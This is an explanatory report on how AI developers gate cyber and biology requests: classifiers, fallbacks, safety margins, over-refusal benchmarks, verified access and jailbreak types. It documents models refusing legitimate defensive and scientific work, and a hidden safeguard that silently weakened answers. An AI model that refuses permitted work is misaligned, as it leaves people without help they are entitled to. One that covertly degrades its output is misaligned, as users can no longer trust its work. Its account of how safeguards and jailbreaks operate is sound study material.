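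At first, OpenAI applied many of its checks to whole accounts rather than single requests, though it said it planned to move mostly to request-level checks. Affected users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the company's verified-access programme. Initially, only a test version of Codex's command-line tool notified users of a switch, although API logs recorded which model had responded. OpenAI promised notices in its other Codex apps within days.

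With GPT-5.6, OpenAI put more emphasis on checking the original model's answer. An OpenAI help page described a pause for a further check, much like the one for Astra, after which the answer either continued or was replaced by a message that the content couldn't be shown. Users could also choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model, and OpenAI promised that this option wouldn't make Codex "silently switch models". If an account sent many risky requests, the extra checks could temporarily apply to everything it sent to the stronger GPT-5.6 models, including questions unrelated to hacking or biology.

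A later version of the page, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, keeps the check but no longer mentions a retry on a weaker model. But in autumn 2026, the troubleshooting guide for Daybreak, OpenAI's verified-access programme for cybersecurity, still listed a message telling users that their request had gone to a fallback model.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, API customers receive an error code and temporarily lose access to the model, rather than being passed to a weaker one. If a customer hasn't given each of its own users a separate identifier, suspicious activity by one user can cut off the whole organisation. OpenAI can also block individual requests from organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain, and the error may arrive in the middle of a streamed answer.

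OpenAI also treats its apps and the API differently when a monitor suspects that Astra is acting without authorisation. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and let the task continue, but through the API the task stops.

Google's *Safety settings* describes a simpler block for the Gemini API, in which a blocked request fails with an error code and the user doesn't receive the blocked content. The page doesn't mention retrying the request on another model. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* also lists reason codes for rejected prompts, including one for a filter that customers can't adjust. These blocks are easier to log than Anthropic's approach because error-monitoring software will detect them, but a user whose harmless request is blocked gets no answer. The comparison is loose because the filters in *Safety settings* cover broad categories such as harassment,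 hate speech and dangerous content, rather than cyber or biology specifically.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards weakened the model's answers to certain requests, instead of refusing them, without telling the user. The model's 319-page system card disclosed that Anthropic was using it to limit Fable 5's usefulness for building frontier language models, including work on training infrastructure and AI chips. The blogger Willison (2026) quoted the passage the day after launch in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

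The system card listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It was concerned that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical restriction would avoid helping those most willing to break the ban.

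Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the reaction was fierce, including from AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. A visible notice would address the secrecy but not Howard's concern about power.

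Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, one day after the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in cyber and biology. Willison quoted its reason for the original choice in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

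Attackers do learn from every notice that a particular wording didn't work. But the same is true in cyber and biology, where Anthropic showed the switch from the beginning despite the danger of mass harm. Hidden weakening also makes errors much harder to find. A researcher whose training code performs badly couldn't tell whether the idea was wrong, the model had made an ordinary mistake, or a safeguard had interfered. The usage record wouldn't list a second model, because Fable 5 would have written the whole answer.

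Anthropic warned that the visible version might produce more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether. The restriction still applies to a narrow set of tasks on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Opus 5 now answers the requests it blocks.

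## How is the line between allowed and blocked requests drawn?

Someone has to decide which requests a classifier should block. In cybersecurity, Anthropic decides by asking whether a kind of help is more useful to attackers or to defenders. In biology and chemistry, it started by blocking a short list of weapons questions, then blocked nearly all requests in those fields on Fable 5, and later allowed some of them again. In all these fields, it also blocks some requests that it believes are harmless.

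### Four categories of cyber request

In early July 2026, Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's cyber classifiers learn to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid, sending stolen data out of a victim's network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences), writing exploits, moving from one hacked machine to the next | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
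| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, testing encryption protocols, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying logs after an attack | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

Defenders also do some of the work in the prohibited category. For example, security teams regularly practise evading antivirus software to check whether their own alarms go off. Anthropic prohibits this anyway because real attackers rely on it and the potential harm is high. Work in the high-risk category makes up more of a security tester's ordinary day. It is legitimate because the tester is authorised, but a classifier can't determine that from the request.

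The engineer who maintains the image library has tasks in several of these categories. Repairing the reported flaw is benign, and writing the exploit is high-risk. Scanning the rest of the library for more flaws could be low-risk or high-risk, depending on how hard the flaws are to find.

The scheme doesn't cover some computer misconduct, including fraud, cheating in games and getting past captchas. Separate classifiers block some of it, and Anthropic doesn't consider all of it harmful. The line also varies between models. Anthropic's earlier help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, lists only prohibited and high-risk uses as blocked on those weaker models, while the blocks on Fable 5 extend well into the low-risk category.

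### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, but they can often fix it without building a working attack. Anthropic cites a long-standing view among security researchers that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. The US government shares this view.

Exploits are closer to the harm. An attacker can sometimes work one out from a public report of a flaw, or from the patch that repairs it, so defenders need to install the patch first. A model that writes exploits automatically gives them less time to do so. Axios reported that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the Windows kernel.

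Test results from Anthropic also support treating the two skills differently. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at finding known flaws from a rough description, reproducing 83.8% of the 1,507 flaws in the CyberGym benchmark against 78.1% for Opus. In a Firefox test, where the models had to build a working exploit from a set of known crashes, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Blocking exploit development on Fable 5 therefore withholds a skill that Opus 4.8 mostly lacks, whereas blocking every search for flaws would withhold one that Opus largely has.

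The two models differ less when they get no description of the flaw. Across about 830 entry points into open-source software, Mythos 5 caused a memory-related crash in 80.0% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's usual protections, so a success there falls short of taking over a real user's browser.

Anthropic decides whether Fable 5 may search for a flaw by asking whether other widely available models could find it. If they could, an attacker gains little from Fable 5, and defenders gain another tool to find and fix the flaw. If only the best human experts could find it, the classifiers should block the request.

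Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A model that found the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a large advantage. The same answer gives no advantage today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Anthropic applied the test to the flaws that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify in June. It said that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws.

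A classifier may have little evidence for judging a request until the model has done much of the work. For example, "Check this library for flaws" reads the same whether the library contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for twenty years.

The baseline also rises with every release. If one company releases a model that finds flaws that are harder to find, its competitors can reasonably conclude that their own models add little by finding them too. Each decision to allow such requests may be sound, since blocking one model achieves little when others offer the same help. But the test measures only what the next model adds and doesn't assess whether the help already available is too dangerous.

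In September Anthropic relaxed this part of the line. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new model may search for vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Opus 5 already allowed such searches, according to the Fable 5.1 system card, so the change fits the test of what other models can do. The classifiers still send requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of binaries (compiled programs without their readable source code) to an Opus model. Outsiders often have only the binary of a commercial product, while its developers have the source, which may be why Anthropic treats binaries and source code differently. The engineer can now ask Fable 5.1 to scan the library's source code, but still can't get it to write the exploit.

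### The safety margin

Harmless and dangerous requests can look alike to a classifier. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. It knew that this would frustrate users, but preferred that to withholding the model's other abilities.

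Because of the margin, the categories don't reliably predict what happens to a request. On Anthropic's July list, taking malware apart to see how it works is benign. Yet an October version of an Anthropic help page warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists it among the tasks that verified access is meant to unlock. Anthropic may have changed its policy in between, or malware analysis may look too much like malware writing for the classifiers to tell them apart.

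The margin also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway, and it has to get past the whole margin to reach the dangerous ones.

All this caution is expensive because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. (These numbers are invented.) A classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then blocks 95 dangerous requests and misses 5, but it also blocks 1% of 9,999,900 harmless requests, or about 100,000. The share of blocks that stop something dangerous is

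95 / (95 + 99,999) ≈ 0.1%

or about one block in a thousand. If the classifier wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless requests, it blocks about 10,000 of them, and roughly one block in a hundred is correct. That classifier handles 99.9% of harmless requests properly, and yet about 99% of its blocks are mistakes. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

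A blocked user is therefore very unlikely to be an attacker. Blocking may still be good policy, because a dangerous answer may do far more harm than a mistaken block. Suppose the developer widens the margin, so that the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1% and the classifier catches 99 of the 100 dangerous requests instead of 95. The change stops four more dangerous requests but adds about 90,000 mistaken blocks, or 22,500 for each dangerous request stopped. That could be worthwhile if each of the four would have helped someone build a biological weapon, but not if they were requests for exploits that the user could get from Opus 4.8.

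The arithmetic treats every request as separate, but a real attacker's requests will be related. An attacker who is blocked once can try again, so catching 95% of requests doesn't mean stopping 95% of attackers. On the other hand, a large attack may need many answers, and each one gives the classifier another chance to catch the attack.

A developer can shrink the margin by moving the threshold, which lets more dangerous requests through, or by building a classifier that better separates dangerous requests from harmless ones. Counting blocked requests before and after the change won't distinguish the two, so the developer also has to test how many dangerous requests the classifier now catches.

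### The wide block in biology and chemistry

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it widened its narrow block on weapons questions to cover most requests about biology and chemistry. By August, it was saying that the launch version had blocked almost all biology queries, so a patient asking about a blood test could trigger a safeguard meant to stop people from developing weapons.

Anthropic's concern about well-resourced groups helps explain why the range of blocked requests is so broad. Blocking a narrow list of weapons questions works against a novice who asks directly for a recipe. An expert team is more likely to ask for help with one difficult step, which may also be part of making a medicine.

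Anthropic gives two examples of how much legitimate and dangerous work can overlap. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A malicious expert could present dangerous work as either kind of project.

Anthropic also argued that models had become better at real scientific work, and illustrated this with the test on adeno-associated virus. According to Anthropic's system card, the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the protein that forms the virus's outer shell, each with a short inserted sequence. The model had to estimate the probability that each variant would assemble into a working shell. Because the sequences were unpublished, it couldn't have learned the answers in training.

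Each model made eight attempts under each of five conditions. In one, it had only its own reasoning and ordinary programming tools. In another, it could also use ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. In the other three, it could train its own protein model on public data, some of which came from a different type of the virus and was therefore potentially misleading. Anthropic scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working variant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The score to beat came from a simple application of ESM-2.

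Mythos 5 had the highest median score in all five conditions, and beat the specialised model ESM-2 by reasoning alone. Every Claude model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onwards also beat ESM-2 this way, including models that Anthropic had released with only the narrow block. Beating ESM-2 therefore can't explain why Fable 5 needed much wider protection than they did. Mythos 5 stood out more when given misleading data, which lowered several other models' scores but not its own. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

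The test has no human baseline, and Anthropic describes the ability it measures as necessary for designing viral shells but not sufficient.

A planning exercise in the same system card gives more direct support for the wide block. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the six biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without such a specialist produced better plans than any of the pairs with one. Graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

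If a model can make up for missing expertise in protecting crops, it may be able to do the same for someone attacking them. But the exercise included only six pairs, and nobody tested their plans in a laboratory. Every pair also had access to the model, so the exercise didn't measure how far behind the non-specialists would have been without it.

### The narrower block

On 6 August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier in its own apps and API. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

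Fable 5 can now answer more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and help doctors and nurses with more clinical tasks. It still doesn't answer many requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's current help page gives the same advice for Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

Anthropic presents this as a better classifier, not just a looser one. It reports checking that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the August post doesn't say how often. The 85% figure is also ambiguous. In August Anthropic applied it to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, so a virologist may have noticed no improvement.

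### Capability thresholds

Developers also publish thresholds that describe how capable a model must be before it needs stronger protection. A threshold measures the model and doesn't decide whether any particular request is acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a lower and a higher level in each field. The OpenAI definitions here come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks:

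| Company and field | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons | CB-2: replaces the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
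| Anthropic, cyber | Tier 1: gives meaningful help with known attack methods, but large operations still need people | Tier 2: runs whole operations alone and develops new attack methods |
| OpenAI, cyber | High: removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |

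The two companies' scales are similar in biology. The lower level covers novices and known weapons, and the higher level covers new weapons. Anthropic widened its block because models might help capable groups that already have some expertise, a danger that neither company's lower level covers.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, as it had with earlier models. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, mainly because Mythos 5 rarely had original ideas and would carry out plans even after noticing flaws in them. But Anthropic found this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team's work on new weapons. In cyber, it placed the model in Tier 1. Anthropic used the thresholds as a minimum, so Fable 5 got its broad blocks in both fields without having crossed the higher threshold in either.

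Mythos 5.1 also stayed below both higher levels, and in November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher level for biology. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. If he is right, a developer has good reason to add protections before a model clearly crosses a threshold.

OpenAI followed the same reasoning when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Its strictest cyber protections now cover GPT-6 Astra, which reached Critical, the company's higher threshold, while Anthropic's cover a model that it placed in the lower tier. This doesn't establish that Astra is better at hacking, since the companies use different definitions and tests.

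The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets one uplift threshold for each field. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. It reaches the cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at the same scale. Google's early-warning levels sit below these thresholds.

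OpenAI and Anthropic describe what they block differently. OpenAI's biology taxonomy depends largely on how much an answer would help someone carry out an experiment. Anthropic's public description for Fable models relies more on the field of research, so a drug designer can expect fallbacks even for legitimate work. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also draws the line partly by user, through its programme for approved testers and defenders.

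Google's adjustable filters for the Gemini API have such broad labels that a virologist or a penetration tester can learn little from them about what the model will answer. Google DeepMind's probes, by contrast, check only for cyberattack requests.

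## How often are legitimate users blocked, and who can have the blocks lifted?

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. A month later, independent testers gave AI agents routine biology tasks, and the strictest setup, which ran one of Anthropic's Opus models, refused 74% of them. The two figures are for different models, but they could differ this much even for a single model, because the people and the work were different.

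### Short questions about biology

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, put 542 questions to 52 models from ten developers. The team works at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and 15 specialists with PhDs wrote the questions by hand. They fall into three sets:

- 249 questions about the most dangerous topics, such as getting past the screening of DNA orders. Models should refuse these for all ordinary users.
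- 149 questions about dual-use research, such as general methods of virus engineering. Models should refuse these for the public but answer them for verified scientists.
- 144 harmless questions, many of them deliberately close to the boundary.

The researchers asked each question ten times, with no tools and no follow-up. Unless the developer's software had already blocked the request, three small models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. Useful replies counted as answers even if they included a warning, and vague replies counted as refusals.

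On the first two sets together, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A single topic, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the questions that the four strictest models should have refused but answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that topic.

Most models answered more than 98% of the questions in the harmless set. Nearly all the exceptions were strict Claude models, including Sonnet 4.6, which answered 76.3%, and Opus 4.7, which answered 78.7%. Their mistaken refusals were concentrated in subjects close to dangerous topics, such as virology and biosafety. A student asking how cells divide would rarely be refused, but one asking general questions about the history of biological weapons might be.

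A model can refuse more dangerous questions without refusing more harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues tested four of the models again in July, some weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the questions it should refuse had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless questions had barely changed. In the first run none of its refusals came from a block in Google's API, and in July nearly all of them did, so Google had probably added a classifier. The rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20, and held steady for Claude Opus 4.8. Comparisons of models on this benchmark can therefore go out of date within weeks.

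SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that only a minority of models have a problem with refusing legitimate science. That is true of the benchmark's harmless questions, but much of a virologist's real work falls among the questions that models are supposed to refuse. A model with a perfect score would turn away every scientist who asked one of the 149 dual-use questions, unless the developer could verify the scientist. BioTIER measures how well a model follows a policy for the general public, not how much that policy hinders professionals or whether the answers that get through are accurate enough to help anyone do harm.

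### Research tasks for agents

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to a scientist's everyday work. It has 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional ones with a hidden hazard, most of them with data files for the agent to inspect. In one routine task, the agent designs small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, much as a team developing an antivenom would. In one of the hazardous tasks, the user asks for help producing "the protein in the FASTA file", and only the file reveals that the protein is toxic.

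Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Combinations that refused many tasks of one kind also refused many of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. They infer that the wording of the request triggers both kinds of refusal.

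The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the contrast. The routine tasks often contain words such as "pathogen", while the team wrote the hazardous ones to avoid obvious warning signs. So the study is good evidence that safeguards react to wording and can miss a danger hidden in a file, but the 74% figure doesn't measure how often a model would refuse a biologist's ordinary requests. The team also doesn't claim that refusing a routine task is always wrong, since some of this research is dual use. *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark run on 19 models, addresses the wording problem with groups of three prompts that describe the same task and differ only in the biological target and its risk class.

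BioSecBench-Refusal separates the provider's blocks from the model's own refusals. In one setup, the provider's software blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model declined only another 4%. But when the block comes first, nobody learns what the model would have done. Outsiders also can't tell whether a block came from a check on the request, a probe or a check on the answer.

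In a second experiment, the agents had to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok identified between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hidden hazards, compared with 13% when they were told to do the work. The gain is small, and it is based on few completed runs because the providers' blocks stopped so many. GPT-5.5 also rejected more of the harmless routine tasks, 20% of them by its own judgement, so some of the improvement may be general caution.

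Outsiders can't test the companies' classifiers separately, so the same group tested six that anyone can download. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports the results on 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks, with the data files pasted into the text. The best performer, Llama Guard 4, flagged 76% of the hazardous tasks but also 55% of the routine ones. It judged 58% of all the tasks correctly, compared with 55% for a classifier that never flagged anything.

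Llama Guard 4 also often gave the wrong reason for flagging a request. Legitimate research triggered its category for weapons of mass harm 34 times, while the hazardous tasks triggered it only 3 times. It flagged most of the hazardous tasks under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because they contained a script or a sequence file.

The follow-up tests the check on the request separately, which the first study couldn't do. However, most of these classifiers were built for general safety, and only Llama Guard 4 explicitly lists biological weapons among its topics. The results are a warning to anyone who plans to protect a biology tool with a free classifier. They don't show how good Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers are, and none of these benchmarks has published results for Fable 5 or GPT-6.

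### Sessions, requests and professions

Safeguards that leave 95% of sessions alone can still block most of the people in some professions. In an invented example, 1,000 people each have one session of 20 requests, and 45 of those sessions contain a single blocked request. Then 95.5% of sessions have no blocked requests, and the classifiers have blocked only about 0.2% of the 20,000 requests. But if 20 of the 1,000 people are biologists and 15 of the 45 blocks fell on them, three-quarters of the biologists were blocked, compared with about 3% of everyone else.

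The difference is larger for agents, because a block at any step can spoil the whole task. If each step independently has a 1% chance of triggering a block, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of at least one block.

A per-session rate can also improve without any change to the classifier. If biologists learn that Fable 5 won't help them and go elsewhere, the share of sessions without a fallback goes up.

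Anthropic has since reported improvements, but mostly as relative figures. It says the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the new model is allowed to search for vulnerabilities. Some of the reduction therefore comes from allowing work that was previously blocked rather than from judging requests better. A security team also can't tell from a relative figure how often it will be blocked.

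The false positive rate also depends on what the company counts as a mistake. As of September 2026, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. Yet as of August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company was still limiting researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. Presumably Anthropic doesn't count a blocked drug developer as a false positive, because it means to block that work, but the effect on the developer is the same. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Anthropic had presented Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, and that the model's launch quickly drew a backlash over the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions.

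### The defenders' complaint

Security workers also object that the safeguards slow them down without slowing attackers. Bianco (2026) makes this case in *The safety penalty*, written for Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. When a model refuses to take apart malware during a live attack, an analyst has to do it by hand, which gives the attacker more time. The attacker can use an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. Defenders used to accept refusals because hosted models were much better, but Bianco argues that open-weight models have now closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, defenders are accepting tighter restrictions for a shrinking advantage.

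Some evidence suggests that models refuse the work defenders most need. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models tested refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 43.8% for hardening systems against attack and 34.3% for malware analysis, but zero for reading logs. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

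Stating a legitimate purpose seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the claim from the refused requests and tried again, the refusal rate for the group that had mentioned authorisation fell to 13.7%. Some of this drop may be chance, since a model that refuses once may answer on a second try. Even so, an engineer might be refused less often by leaving out a statement such as "I maintain this software".

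The models in this study date from 2024 and include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Their refusals came mostly from training rather than from separate classifiers. The percentages are now out of date, but the reason for the refusals still exists.

In the best-known recent case, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and the company wanted to use AI to reconstruct what they had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The team did in hours what would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

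Bianco writes that the switch delayed the response, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) names the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's earlier disclosure mentions no delay and names neither the models nor the providers. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* agrees with this advice and recommends testing any commercial model on real malicious files in advance.

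The case shows that safeguards can block genuine emergency work. It doesn't show that the block did Hugging Face much harm, since the replacement did the job and kept sensitive data in-house. Bianco responds, persuasively, that hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, and that most organisations couldn't set one up in the middle of an attack. A hospital or a town council might have had no other model to use.

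### Verified access

Developers' main reply is verified access, which supplies the information that was missing from the engineer's request.

In spring 2026, access differed widely between the two largest companies. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI was adding tiers to Trusted Access for Cyber, which it had launched earlier that year, and offering the top tier a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Both companies have since rebuilt their programmes. OpenAI's is now part of Daybreak, and Anthropic added a second programme for the life sciences.

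| Programme and tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Cyber Verification, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Proof of identity or business registration, description of the work, multi-factor authentication |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Also evidence of the team's record, background checks, company-controlled devices |
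| Anthropic Cyber Verification, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review together with the US government |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification | Life sciences organisations | Anthropic's strongest models for internal research and development | Verification of the organisation; by invitation |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies, governments | Incident response, malware analysis and patch testing, on some models | Identity and trust checks, review of the intended use |
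| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced security testing, with fewer refusals on the newest models | Approval of the organisation, and a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of approved users, but since October it has included the model's successors, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, in every tier of the cyber programme. An independent researcher who sends in a photo ID, and a selfie if asked, can now use Anthropic's strongest public model for defensive work with fewer blocks. Members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first shared Mythos with selected partners, move to Specialized Access and need no new approval for current models.

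OpenAI lifts fewer blocks for individuals on its strongest models. Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and earlier models, but on GPT-6 Astra the standard safeguards still apply to them unless their organisation has Daybreak Red. On GPT-6.2 Astra, only Daybreak Red lifts any blocks, and individuals can't apply for it. For individual defenders, the contrast that Axios described in April has reversed.

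The life sciences programme is much narrower. Anthropic set it up with the US government to give verified organisations access to the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.1, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, describes it as invite-only. Approval for cyber work leaves the biology safeguards in place. Scientists with a legitimate use for dual-use answers, the group that BioTIER's middle set is concerned with, therefore have fewer ways to get access than security workers do.

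Users have to give up some privacy to get access. Anthropic requires everyone in the cyber programme, except organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos, to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. For Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic can keep data beyond the usual 30 days if its systems have flagged the data or the law requires it. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes an option the company is introducing to store the data in a cloud the customer controls. OpenAI customers approved for Daybreak have to arrange any exemption from data retention separately. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to decide whether to let its attack logs, including stolen credentials, be stored on another company's servers.

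Anthropic reserves exploit development for organisations, so a penetration tester who works alone can't qualify. A small testing firm without formal accreditation needs at least two certified testers and a year of business registration. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police, and with those in countries where the authorities might compel them to share access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets approved users simply pass their access on to customers. Anthropic approves some security services and defensive products individually, but not yet products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. OpenAI directs such businesses to a separate partner programme.

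As an open-source maintainer, the engineer could join Defense Access as an individual and get help confirming that the reported flaw is real. But a separate tier, Red Team Access, covers exploit development, so Claude may still refuse to write the working exploit unless the engineer's employer applies for that tier.

Both companies warn that approved users may still have legitimate work refused. In many business accounts, an administrator must first assign the access, and OpenAI leaves its Daybreak setting off until someone turns it on for a request. Marshall and colleagues point out that approval systems can also let in the wrong people, because approved users can share their credentials, impostors can fake them, and it is easier to verify who people are than what they intend.

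Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is slowing Red Team Access decisions. The intruders at Hugging Face moved through several of its internal systems in one weekend, so a company that applied only after discovering such an attack would probably get its answer too late.

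## How well do the safeguards hold against deliberate attempts to get past them?

A classifier that catches nearly every dangerous request in a fixed test may still fail against someone who keeps trying. Developers therefore have people attack their safeguards before release, a practice called red-teaming. In these tests, Fable 5's cyber safeguards held up much better than those on earlier Claude models, but skilled testers still got partway past them within days.

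Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how much blocked behaviour they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only the probably harmless requests in the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets a specific kind of dangerous help. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so an attacker doesn't need a new jailbreak for each step of an attack.

Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, so UK AISI's tests of it give an idea of what a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would make available. According to the findings UK AISI shared with Anthropic, Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. UK AISI judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once the attacker was inside. The model didn't complete a similar simulation with some basic defences, and neither simulation had active defenders.

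### The tests before launch

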